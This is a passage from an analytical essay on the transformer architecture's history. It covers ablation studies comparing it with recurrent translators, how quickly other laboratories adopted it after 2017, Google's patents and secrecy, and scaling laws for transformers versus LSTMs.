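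The argument that shorter paths make connections between distant words easier to learn has held up less well. One of the conference reviewers asked for evidence from long sentences. Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested the argument in *Why Self-Attention?*, using the rule that a German verb must agree with its subject. They gave trained translation networks two German versions of an English sentence, one with the right verb form and one with the wrong one, and counted how often each network assigned the right version a higher probability.

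When more than ten words separated the subject and verb, the transformer chose correctly 97.1% of the time and the best recurrent translator 96.3%. At distances of 13 words or more, the recurrent network did as well as the transformer or better. The convolutional translator was right 84.9% of the time, although its paths are shorter than a recurrent network's. Widening its window raised this to 91.3% but slightly lowered its BLEU score. So short paths do not explain much of the transformer's advantage, at least at the distances found in ordinary sentences.

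Tang and colleagues did find that the transformer was clearly better at choosing between the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as the German noun "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people. They also found that the transformer's lead over a recurrent translator disappeared when they trained both on about 135,000 sentence pairs instead of 5.9 million.

### Translation scores and training cost

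Vaswani and colleagues trained the base model for 12 hours on eight GPUs and a big model with 213 million parameters for three and a half days. They compared both with the best earlier systems, including Google's recurrent GNMT, Facebook's convolutional translator and Shazeer's LSTM with specialised sub-networks.

| System | English-German BLEU | Training FLOP | English-French BLEU | Training FLOP |
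|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional translator | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with sub-networks | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

At equal quality, the transformer reduced compute by at least a factor of three to seven, depending on the comparison. This is a lower bound because no two systems have exactly the same score. On German, the base transformer beat GNMT by 2.7 points with a seventh of the compute, and beat the convolutional translator by 2.1 points with about a third. On French, the base model scored below all the earlier systems, but the big model beat GNMT and the convolutional translator with about a sixth of their compute. "Attention Is All You Need" gives the big model's French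 score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. At 41.0, the lead over the convolutional translator is only half a point, though the compute saving is the same.

Single systems make a fairer comparison than ensembles, because training several copies of a network and combining their predictions takes a lot of compute to gain a point or two. Comparing the transformer with an ensemble therefore gives a much larger factor. In the same paper, an ensemble of eight GNMT networks scored 26.3 on German with 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 55 times the compute of the base transformer.

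The FLOP figures are also estimates based on chip time, not counts of arithmetic. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and an estimated speed for each GPU model. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the basic GNMT network for French took about six days on 96 GPUs. At the assumed 2.8 trillion operations per second for each GPU, this gives the 1.4 × 10²⁰ in the table. That figure seems to leave out a second training stage of about three days, which raised GNMT's French score from 39.0 to 39.9, so the comparison slightly favors GNMT. More importantly, the transformer's saving is in chip time, and some of it comes from keeping the chips busier, with only the rest coming from learning more per operation.

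A difference of one BLEU point between two systems can easily come from details of training or of how translations are chosen, and it may not mean that the translations are better. GNMT's second stage of training raised the score of an eight-network ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16, but human judges who rated 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6 gave an average of 4.46 before and 4.44 after. A better rule for choosing among candidate translations raised another GNMT score from 30.3 to 31.4 with no change to the network.

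The design also worked on a task other than translation. With little tuning, a four-layer transformer learned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences from about 40,000 examples. It scored 91.3 on a standard test, compared with 91.7 for the best specialised system trained on the same data. Earlier recurrent encoder-decoders had done poorly with so few examples.

### What the original ablations tested

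An ablation removes or changes one component of a model to see how much it contributed. Vaswani and colleagues changed the base model in several ways and scored the resulting versions on a set of English-German sentences separate from the one used in the main comparison.

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
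| Two layers in each half instead of six | 23.7 |
| Feed-forward step twice as wide | 26.2 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| Learned position vectors instead of sine waves | 25.7 |

Removing dropout, one of the borrowed parts, lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than going from eight heads to one did. The sine waves did no better than learned position vectors like those of Gehring and colleagues. Adding layers helped a good deal up to six. Eight layers scored slightly worse, at 25.5, though perplexity improved a little.

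Some of these differences are small, and one reviewer wanted significance tests. A bigger gap in the evidence is that no experiment replaced self-attention with recurrent or convolutional layers and kept everything else the same. The comparison with GNMT changed dozens of things at once. The paper therefore showed that the transformer as a whole worked, but not how much self-attention contributed. Two groups investigated this question in 2018.

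### A recurrent translator with the transformer's training methods

Chen and colleagues at Google suspected that new designs were getting credit for the "bag of tricks" that came with them. They built RNMT+, a recurrent translator based on GNMT, with several of the transformer's supporting techniques. It had four attention heads instead of one, layer normalization inside each LSTM cell, and label smoothing. It also used a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) that started low and rose gradually, and synchronous training, in which all the GPUs finish their share of a batch before the parameters are updated. GNMT's GPUs had sent in their updates independently.

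Some of the changes in RNMT+ did not come from the transformer, such as having all six encoder layers read the sentence in both directions. In GNMT, only the bottom encoder layer did this. RNMT+ was still an LSTM translator with no self-attention.

| System | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 |
| Convolutional translator | 25.01 | 39.49 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 39.43 |
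| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 |

RNMT+ beat the big transformer on both tests, by 0.55 points on German and 0.27 on French. The transformer scored lower than in its original paper, mainly because Chen and colleagues did not average several saved copies of each network or clean up the output afterwards. They treated all the networks they trained the same way, so this doesn't affect the ranking. Six of the transformer's eight inventors co-wrote the conference version of Chen and colleagues' paper, so the comparison was not an attempt by rivals to belittle the transformer.

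Taken at face value, the result means that a well-built LSTM could translate as well as a model based on self-attention. Self-attention did reduce the GPU time needed for training, however. RNMT+ trained on 32 GPUs and the big transformer on 16. Both took about 120 hours on French, and on German they took 40 and 48 hours respectively. RNMT+ therefore needed about twice as much GPU time on French and 1.7 times as much on German. This is a real advantage for the transformer, but much smaller than its sixfold or sevenfold saving over GNMT.

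Chen and colleagues then removed the borrowed techniques one at a time on the French task. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 points and the transformer 0.2. With a single attention head, RNMT+ lost 0.6 and the transformer 0.9. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ lost 1.3 points, while the transformer's training became unstable and failed. Neither network could train without layer normalization unless its other settings changed too. The three measured losses for RNMT+ add up to about 2.5 points, more than its whole lead over GNMT, so the techniques' effects evidently depend on one another.

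They also combined the encoder of one system with the decoder of the other. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, about the same as RNMT+ alone. A recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92, worse than either original system. Self-attention seems to have been better for encoding the source sentence, and recurrence at least as good for generating the translation. The best results came from encoders with both kinds of layer. Stacking transformer layers on top of a recurrent encoder scored 41.67 on French, and using the two encoders side by side scored 28.84 on German.

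Google later put this kind of hybrid into its main translation product. Caswell and Liang (2020), in *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, report that a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder had replaced GNMT. In their tests, most of the transformer's quality gain came from the encoder, and the recurrent decoder produced translations much faster. Scores rose by an average of 5 BLEU points across more than a hundred languages, although cleaner data and several other changes also contributed.

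### Changing one component at a time

Tobias Domhan, at Amazon, asked the same question in a more controlled way. *How Much Attention Do You Need?* (Domhan, 2018) describes a small language for specifying translation networks as combinations of standard blocks. This let him turn a recurrent translator into a transformer step by step, with the same code and training settings. He used 5.9 million English-German sentence pairs, 4.5 million Latvian-English pairs, and about 200,000 English-German pairs from talks. He usually trained each version three times and averaged the scores.

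The starting point was a plain LSTM translator with one attention step. On the large English-German set the scores went as follows.

| Version | BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent translator | 23.8 | |
| Several attention heads | 24.4 | +0.6 |
| Position vectors | 24.1 | −0.3 |
| Layer normalization | 24.0 | −0.1 |
| Attention to the source in every decoder layer | 25.5 | +1.5 |
| Feed-forward step after each attention or recurrent step | 26.7 | +1.2 |
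| Self-attention in place of the recurrent layers (the transformer) | 27.6 | +0.9 |

The version that scored 26.7 is a transformer with LSTMs in place of self-attention. It closes 2.9 points of the 3.8-point gap between the plain recurrent translator and the transformer. By this measure, about a quarter of the gain came from self-attention and the rest from the transformer's other features. Self-attention's share was about a fifth on Latvian and an eighth on the small set of talks.

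These shares depend on the starting point. A stronger recurrent translator, which fed the decoder's output at each step back in at the next, scored 25.5 before any of these changes. The transformer scored only 2.1 points higher, and self-attention provided over 40% of that gain. Domhan also converted a convolutional translator. On German, it started 3.7 points behind the transformer, and self-attention accounted for 0.7 of those points. On Latvian, it started 3.1 points behind and still trailed by 2.1 with the full recipe, so self-attention accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

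The measured gain from each change also depends on the order in which the changes were made. Using several attention heads added 0.6 points when the network had one attention step, but only 0.3 once every decoder layer had its own. Adding the feed-forward steps also made the network bigger, and a bigger network usually does better whatever its design. None of these studies added self-attention to the plain translator first and the rest afterwards, so it isn't clear how well self-attention would have done without the other changes.

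Domhan's other results agree well with those from the hybrids. When he replaced self-attention in the decoder alone, the German score fell from 27.6 to 27.4 with an LSTM and did not fall with convolutions. The same replacements in the encoder lowered it to 27.2 with an LSTM and 26.6 with convolutions. He also trained a decoder with no self-attention, recurrence or convolution, which received only the previous word, its position and the source sentence. It scored 25.3, almost level with the stronger recurrent translator.

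Self-attention added nearly a BLEU point in Domhan's experiments and nothing in those of Chen and colleagues. The results probably differ because Domhan's networks for the large datasets used vectors of only 256 numbers, and he didn't try to design the best possible recurrent network. Chen and colleagues did, and they let it use twice the GPU time. For translation in 2018, self-attention by itself seems to have added between zero and one BLEU point and cut GPU time by up to half.

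Translation may also have understated what attention does, because the decoder always has access to the source sentence. Self-attention mixes information between positions and chooses the mixture according to the content. Later experiments on language modelling separate these two functions. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) describes a transformer that mixes positions with a fixed random table, the same for every text. It was competitive with an ordinary transformer on most tasks but not on language modelling. A second version, which computed its weights from the text using random query and key matrices that training never adjusted, was competitive on language modelling too.

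The gMLP network of 2021 provides similar evidence. It mixes positions using weights that stay fixed after training. According to a summary in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), gMLP matched the transformer's perplexity at filling in missing words but did worse on tasks that involve comparing sentences, and its designers closed the gap by adding a single small attention head. Weights that depend on the content seem to matter for language, even if something cruder can replace much of the rest of a transformer.

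### One idea or a new combination?

The NIPS reviewers of "Attention Is All You Need" already disagreed in 2017 about how novel the transformer was. One called the architecture "entirely novel". Another gave a description that fits the record better, writing that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves", but that combining them and finding the details that made them work was a major achievement.

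Domhan's steps let us roughly divide the gain by date. Position vectors, layer normalization and attention in every decoder layer were in use by May 2017, and together added 1.1 points to the recurrent translator's score. The transformer paper introduced multiple attention heads in this form, repeated feed-forward steps, and self-attention in place of recurrence, which added the other 2.7. So about 70% of the improvement over a plain recurrent translator arrived in one publication, subject to the reservations above about order and network size. That supports calling the paper a lump. But the 2.7 points came from three separate changes, and the largest share came from the feed-forward steps, which are about the oldest and least surprising component of the design.

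The transformer's one bold idea was to remove recurrence altogether and use self-attention instead. Making that work depended on many smaller choices. The more sympathetic reviewer spent a long time rebuilding the system and found that many necessary settings appeared only in the code. The learning-rate schedule mattered a great deal, and the simple SGD optimizer that worked for LSTMs seemed to fail. Vaswani and colleagues credit team member Niki Parmar with building and tuning "countless model variants". This fits Hanson's view that big ideas need many small ones to support them. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could fairly reply that the small ones were worth finding only because of the big one.

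Judged by translation scores, the transformer was not an exceptionally large step. In September 2016 GNMT had raised the best published English-German result from about 20.7 to 24.6. Nine months later the big transformer scored 28.4, which was 2.4 points above the best single system. A point is probably harder to gain at 28 than at 21, and the transformer also reduced the compute needed for training, which GNMT did not clearly do. Even so, a researcher in 2018 who had seen only translation results could reasonably have described the transformer as one of several large steps, and one whose benefits a determined team could mostly transfer to an LSTM within a year.

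That judgement applies to training runs of around 10²⁰ FLOP or less, on mostly short sentences. The transformer's clearest advantage in 2018 was that it used chips more efficiently. Translation experiments at one size could not show whether its lead would stay constant or grow as laboratories spent more.

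## 2017 to 2020: how quickly other laboratories adopted it

Vaswani and colleagues posted their paper on June 12, 2017, with a link to their code. Machine translation has the clearest records of how soon other laboratories caught up, because of an annual contest called WMT. Teams in the contest translate the same news stories, and human judges rate the results.

### Translation

Teams submitted their translations to the 2017 contest in April and May, before the transformer paper was out, so the entries show the field as it stood just before the transformer. *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the LSTMs with attention that the translation company SYSTRAN entered. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) describes the university's entries in twelve translation directions. Edinburgh's English-Chinese system, a recurrent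 network, had the highest BLEU score in that direction, 36.3, and the judges ranked it joint first, according to *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* (2020).

A year later most of the field had switched. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, counted 29 systems based on the transformer, four on the older recurrent design with attention, three on phrase tables and two on hand-written rules. Transformers made up 76% of the systems they classified and 88% of the neural ones. Microsoft, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and the Japanese telecoms company NTT all entered transformers, and so did universities in Helsinki, Prague and Valencia, so the design was not limited to companies with huge budgets. *Online Learning Meets Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) notes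 that most of the 2019 entries were also transformers.

*Context in Neural Machine Translation*, a review from January 2019, slightly overstates the count when it attributes "virtually all systems" at the 2018 contest to the transformer. Several entries mixed transformers with other models. Edinburgh combined two transformers with two deep recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish, and used only recurrent networks for its other languages. Cambridge combined two transformer-like models with a recurrent one, a convolutional one and a phrase-based system. LMU Munich used simple recurrent networks, as it had the year before.

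Microsoft had a strong transformer well before the 2018 conference. In March 2018, nine months after Google's paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported a system whose translations bilingual judges could not distinguish in quality from those of professionals. The judges gave Microsoft's best combination an average of 69.0 out of 100, the professional translations 68.5, and the best system from the 2017 contest, by the Chinese company Sogou, 62.3. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined the claim and found several problems with the test data. Those problems affect the comparison with humans but have little bearing on whether Microsoft had a good transformer.

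Hassan and colleagues started from the settings in Google's released code, and the bare transformer was not enough. Trained on 18 million sentence pairs, it scored 24.2 BLEU, against 26.4 for Sogou's ensemble. The team then added back-translation, in which a second network translates ordinary English text into Chinese to produce extra training pairs. That raised the score to 25.6. Training the two translation directions to correct each other brought it to 26.5, and a second decoder that revised the first draft brought it to 27.4. A combination of nine systems, some of them trained on extra data, reached 28.5. So Microsoft gained more than four points from additions to the transformer, and needed about half of that just to catch up with the previous year's winner. (The comparison is harsh on the bare transformer, since it sets a single network against an ensemble.)

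Facebook followed in June 2018 with *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018), which rebuilt the big transformer in the company's own software and sped up its training. On one machine with eight GPUs, the first version took 1,429 minutes to reach a chosen level of loss. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, much larger batches of text and a higher learning rate cut this to 294 minutes. With 128 GPUs it took 32 minutes. A longer run of 85 minutes produced a record score of 29.3 on English-German, and one of eight and a half hours produced a record 43.2 on English-French.

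The English-German record had already risen twice by then. Ahmed and colleagues at Salesforce reached 28.9 with a modified transformer in November 2017, against Google's original 28.4. Shaw and colleagues at Google retook the record with 29.2 in March 2018. These margins are too small to show that either company was ahead, but Salesforce had matched Google's best published result within five months of its publication.

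### Pretraining, a second idea

Outside translation, it is harder to tell what the transformer itself contributed, because pretraining was spreading through the field at the same time. Pretraining means first training a network to predict words in a large amount of ordinary text, then adapting it to a task such as answering questions. The first stage needs no human labels, which is a great help because ordinary text is plentiful and most language tasks have few labelled examples.

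Pretraining did not require a transformer. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google pretrained LSTMs in 2015. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, which trains an LSTM on Wikipedia articles and then fine-tunes it, that is, continues training it on examples of the task itself. ULMFiT beat the best earlier results on six text-classification tests and cut the error rate by 18 to 24% on most of them. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many.

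Matthew Peters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed in February with ELMo. They pretrained LSTMs that read text in both directions, then used the networks' internal vectors as extra input for a separate model built for each task. This improved on the best previous results in six varied tasks. By early 2018, researchers had good evidence for pretraining, and the evidence in these two papers came entirely from recurrent networks.

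OpenAI put the two ideas together in the first GPT, short for generatively pretrained transformer. *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) announced it on June 11, one day short of a year after Google's paper. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used only the decoder half of the transformer, a variant that Google researchers had introduced a few months earlier to generate Wikipedia-style articles. GPT had twelve layers and 117 million parameters. They pretrained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each task with very few changes. It set new records on 9 of 12 tests. On one test, which asks for the right ending to a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%.

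Accounts from inside OpenAI describe the laboratory adopting the transformer quickly. Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT, began experimenting with the transformer soon after Google published it, according to Neil in the New Yorker. Radford told Steven Levy of Wired in 2023 that he had made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years. The Algorithmic Bridge, commenting on Levy's article, credits Ilya Sutskever, another of the GPT paper's four authors, with seeing the transformer's value immediately. In a passage that Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023) reprints, Radford recalls a late night in the office when he thought of things the model surely couldn't do, wrote quick tests, and found that it could "kind of" do them. People tell such stories after a success, and Radford's remark about the two weeks is not a measurement. But he had worked on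 recurrent language models before, so he could notice a difference.

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* reports two ablations that give a better idea of how much the transformer and pretraining each contributed. Replacing the transformer with a pretrained LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, and using the transformer without pretraining lowered it by 14.8 points. The pretrained LSTM therefore beat the transformer without pretraining by 9.2 points.

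On these numbers pretraining mattered more than the architecture, though I would not lean on the exact ratio.

The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units, while the transformer had twelve layers, so part of the transformer's 5.6-point lead may come from a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues had just found that careful design could improve a recurrent network substantially. The comparison also didn't include an LSTM without pretraining, so it can't show whether pretraining helps a transformer more than it helps an LSTM.

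GPT and ELMo also differed in their training text. Radford and colleagues trained GPT on whole books because books contain long stretches of connected writing. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so ELMo could not learn long-range structure from it. LSTMs still did better than GPT on some tests. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an LSTM that read text one byte at a time scored 93.2%, against 91.3% for GPT.

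Google took the lead in this line of work in October 2018, four months after OpenAI's GPT, with BERT, by Jacob Devlin and colleagues. BERT uses the encoder half of the transformer and learns by filling in missing words, so it can draw on the text on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT uses only the text before it. *GPT-1*, a set of reading notes on OpenAI's paper, gives averages of 79.6 for BERT and 75.1 for GPT on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Radford and colleagues reported 72.8 for GPT, but the BERT paper's average leaves out one troublesome test. The 79.6 is for the smaller of two BERT models, which Devlin and colleagues made the same size as GPT but trained on more text.

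Other laboratories trained their own transformers within a year of BERT. Facebook published XLM, a pretrained transformer for several languages, in January 2019. Baidu's ERNIE, trained on Chinese text, came out in April. In July Facebook's RoBERTa showed that BERT had been trained far too briefly, and that the same design, given more text and longer training, could match or beat BERT's successors. In September Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for this work, trained a transformer with 8.3 billion parameters, mainly to demonstrate how to spread one model across hundreds of chips.

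### Google's own products

Outside researchers used the transformer in their products sooner than Google did in its own. ModernMT, a small translation company, was already selling a service based on a big transformer in July 2018, and entered it in that year's WMT. Google did not describe replacing GNMT in its main translation service until June 2020, when Caswell and Liang reported its hybrid successor, though it may have made the switch earlier. Google Search began using BERT in October 2019, at first for about one in ten English-language queries in the United States.

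Google had sensible reasons to wait. It already had a good translator, and a service with so many users has to be fast and cheap to run, which the hybrid's recurrent decoder helped with. An inventor with a working product may have less to gain from a new design than a newcomer does.

Attention, the previous change of design, also reached products quickly. Bahdanau and colleagues published it in September 2014, and by 2016 Baidu, Google and SYSTRAN all had large-scale recurrent translators that used it. So the transformer spread quickly, as good ideas in machine translation already did.

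### Paper, code, people and patents

"Attention Is All You Need" left out many of the settings other laboratories needed. Google's Tensor2Tensor library made them available to everyone, and Microsoft's team used them directly.

Google's code helped other groups start using the transformer, but they soon had their own versions. *Sockeye* (2017), which introduced Amazon's translation toolkit that December, lists Google's Tensor2Tensor and a separate toolkit, Marian, as software for training transformers. Amazon's toolkit could train them too. At WMT 2018, teams built transformers with all three and with OpenNMT, a toolkit from Harvard and SYSTRAN. By December 2020, according to *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Amazon's translation service ran on Sockeye and Microsoft's on Marian, while Google had retired Tensor2Tensor.

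Staff moves explain little of the early spread. None of the transformer's eight inventors was working for Microsoft, Facebook or OpenAI in 2018. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021, and by 2023 all eight had left Google, several of them to found AI companies, but other laboratories were already using the design by then. The one move that Ott and colleagues record was from Facebook to Google, by David Grangier, who had worked on both Facebook's convolutional translator and its fast transformer. Moves made before the transformer was published probably mattered more. Sutskever had co-written the 2014 sequence-to-sequence paper at Google before helping to found OpenAI, so OpenAI had someone who understood the problem the transformer solved.

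Google also applied for patents. Its Canadian application (Google, 2018), which led to a patent in October 2023, claims priority from a US filing of May 23, 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), a US patent of July 2020, names all eight inventors. *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) is a patent application for the decoder-only version, the kind that GPT uses. Google filed another application in the original patent family as late as January 2024.

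Google is not publicly known to have sued anyone over these patents. It had also released Tensor2Tensor under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users of the code a licence to any patents that the contributed code would infringe. It is less clear whether that protects a company that wrote its own transformer from scratch. The patents seem to have slowed nobody down. Google could have tried to use them to restrict the design but, as far as outsiders can tell, chose not to.

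### How long the lead lasted

| Date | Event | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google publishes the paper and code | 0 |
| November 2017 | Salesforce passes Google's English-German score | 5 |
| December 2017 | Amazon's Sockeye and the Marian toolkit can train transformers | 6 |
| March 2018 | Microsoft's Chinese-English translator | 9 |
| June 2018 | Facebook's fast training; OpenAI's GPT | 12 |
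| October 2018 | 29 of 38 systems at WMT; Google's BERT | 16 |
| January 2019 | Facebook's XLM | 19 |
| April 2019 | Baidu's ERNIE | 22 |
| September 2019 | Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model | 27 |
| October 2019 | Google Search starts to use BERT | 28 |
| June 2020 | Google describes its transformer hybrid for translation | 36 |

Google alone had the transformer for perhaps a few months before publication. Its lead in translation lasted between five months and a year after the paper, depending on whether Salesforce's narrow record or the stronger results from Microsoft and Facebook are taken as the end of it. In pretraining, Google started out behind OpenAI. On the second test, the transformer looks much more like an ordinary innovation than a discovery that leaves one team far ahead.

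OpenAI later pulled ahead with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but all its main rivals were also using the transformer, so exclusive access to the design cannot explain its lead.

### If Google had kept it secret

An obvious objection is that the information leaked quickly, in Hanson's terms, because Google published it. The leading laboratories have since become much less willing to publish such work.

Some leading laboratories have since become less open about their research. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, including its size, as well as the hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google also left the model's size and architectural details out of its report on PaLM 2. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started holding back "strategic" papers on generative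 AI for six months. One researcher there told the newspaper that it was hard to imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

However, secrecy doesn't always delay other laboratories for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but it did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming, and published its parameters and an account of how it was trained. Microsoft and Facebook had taken longer than that to publish strong transformers, even though they had Google's code.

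But information about o1 was easy for rivals to get. OpenAI sold access to the model, so everyone knew the approach worked, and OpenAI revealed the general idea in its announcement. Rivals would have had neither clue if OpenAI had used the model only for its own research. DeepSeek may also have been working on something similar already, in which case the four months are weak evidence of how long copying takes.

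Keeping the transformer secret would probably have given little advantage in 2018. Facebook had its own parallel convolutional translator, and RNMT+ matched the transformer's quality with about twice the GPU time. Pretraining methods were public and worked with LSTMs. Many groups had published parts of the design, so one of them might well have assembled it within a year or two, though that is a guess. How much other laboratories lost by not having it would have depended on how much its advantage grew as models got larger.

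Given this objection, the adoption record is good evidence about how fast a large idea spreads when its inventors publish it with working code, but much weaker evidence about an idea that a laboratory keeps for internal use. Such evidence has also become harder to collect since 2023, because if a laboratory found something as useful as the transformer and told nobody, the discovery would not appear in any table of dates.

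## Scaling since 2018, and whether recurrent networks could have done the same

In 2018 nobody knew whether the transformer's lead would grow as laboratories spent more on training. OpenAI did the most to test how much the design itself could achieve, making its first GPT more than a thousand times larger over the next two years while changing very little else.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

GPT-1 was close to the decoder half of the 2017 transformer, but Radford and colleagues replaced the sine waves that encoded position with learned vectors and used a smoother function in the feed-forward step. GPT-2, released in February 2019, applied layer normalization at the start of each step instead of the end. Papernotes' *GPT-2*, a retrospective summary, credits this change with keeping such a deep network trainable. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 with the same design, except that every other layer restricted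 attention to nearby tokens to save computation.

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 768 | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Longest text, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁹ | about 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ |

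OpenAI estimated GPT-1's compute from chip time. It published no figure for GPT-2, so that entry is an outside estimate, accurate only to an order of magnitude. GPT-3's compute figure matches the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, applied to its 300 billion training tokens. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, parameters grew about 1,500-fold and compute nearly 4,000-fold.

GPT-1 needed fine-tuning for each task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested GPT-2 without it. Given a document and a series of questions, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a test of conversational question answering. It equalled or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples.

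*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports results for a model trained in four sizes, and they improved with each step up. In one test, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires remembering the earlier sentences. Accuracy rose from 46% at 117 million parameters to 55%, 60% and finally 63% at 1.5 billion. The largest version also set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on them. The exception was the Billion Word benchmark, where its perplexity was 42, worse than the record of 22. That benchmark shuffles its sentences, so the ability to use long passages doesn't help.

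GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. After seeing some worked sums, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters, trained the same way on the same text, got only about half of the sums right. Loss improved smoothly between the two sizes, so this is a real case of what the made-up IQ example describes, in which steady underlying progress looks sudden from outside.

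However, all of these models are transformers. Comparing them shows how much a transformer gains from scale, but a recurrent network might have gained as much from the same compute.

### Scaling curves for both designs

Researchers found scaling laws in recurrent networks before they found them in transformers. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used roughly 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to measure how error falls as training data grows. Their paper came out six months after the transformer paper, but none of their models was a transformer. For language, they trained LSTMs and another recurrent design, the recurrent highway network, on samples of 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word text, and searched for the best network size for each sample.

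Loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about −0.066, so ten times as much data lowered the loss by 14%. The two kinds of network had almost the same exponent. Making the LSTM deeper or changing the optimizer moved the whole curve up or down by a few percent but didn't change its slope. Hestness and colleagues found the same pattern in image and speech recognition and concluded that better architectures shift the curve without steepening it.

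If that held for the transformer too, recurrent networks would have improved at the same rate with scale, and could have matched it with a fixed multiple of the compute. A laboratory could also choose its architecture through small experiments, as Hestness and colleagues suggested. But their language tests could hardly have revealed an advantage in using long texts, because the sentences were in shuffled order and the networks passed learning signals back through only 80 words during training.

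The difference between transformers and recurrent networks became visible in longer passages. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, not counting the vectors for the vocabulary, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages. With the best choice of model size, loss fell with compute at an exponent of −0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Four months later, GPT-3, which many of the same researchers built, had a loss close to the extended curve.

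Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. Near the start of a passage, the LSTMs predicted as well as transformers with the same number of parameters. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens, while the transformers' kept improving to the end of the passage.

The likely reason is memory. A transformer stores keys and values for all the text it has processed, which in GPT-3 comes to about 2.4 million numbers per token, or nearly 5 billion for a full 2,048 tokens. Google's largest LSTM language model of 2016 carried forward fewer than 20,000 numbers, however long the text was. GPT-3 is a much bigger model, but an LSTM of any size has to select what to keep before later text shows what is needed, while a transformer can make that selection later.

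*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), from Amazon, provides a clean comparison of how LSTMs and transformers scale on speech. Droppo and Elibol trained networks on 23,000 hours of recordings to predict the next ten slices of sound, each a hundredth of a second long, using either an LSTM or a transformer to handle the context. Loss approached the same floor of 0.306 in both cases, which suggests that the floor depends on the data rather than the architecture. Above that floor, loss fell faster with compute for the transformer (an exponent of −0.197) than for the LSTM (−0.167).

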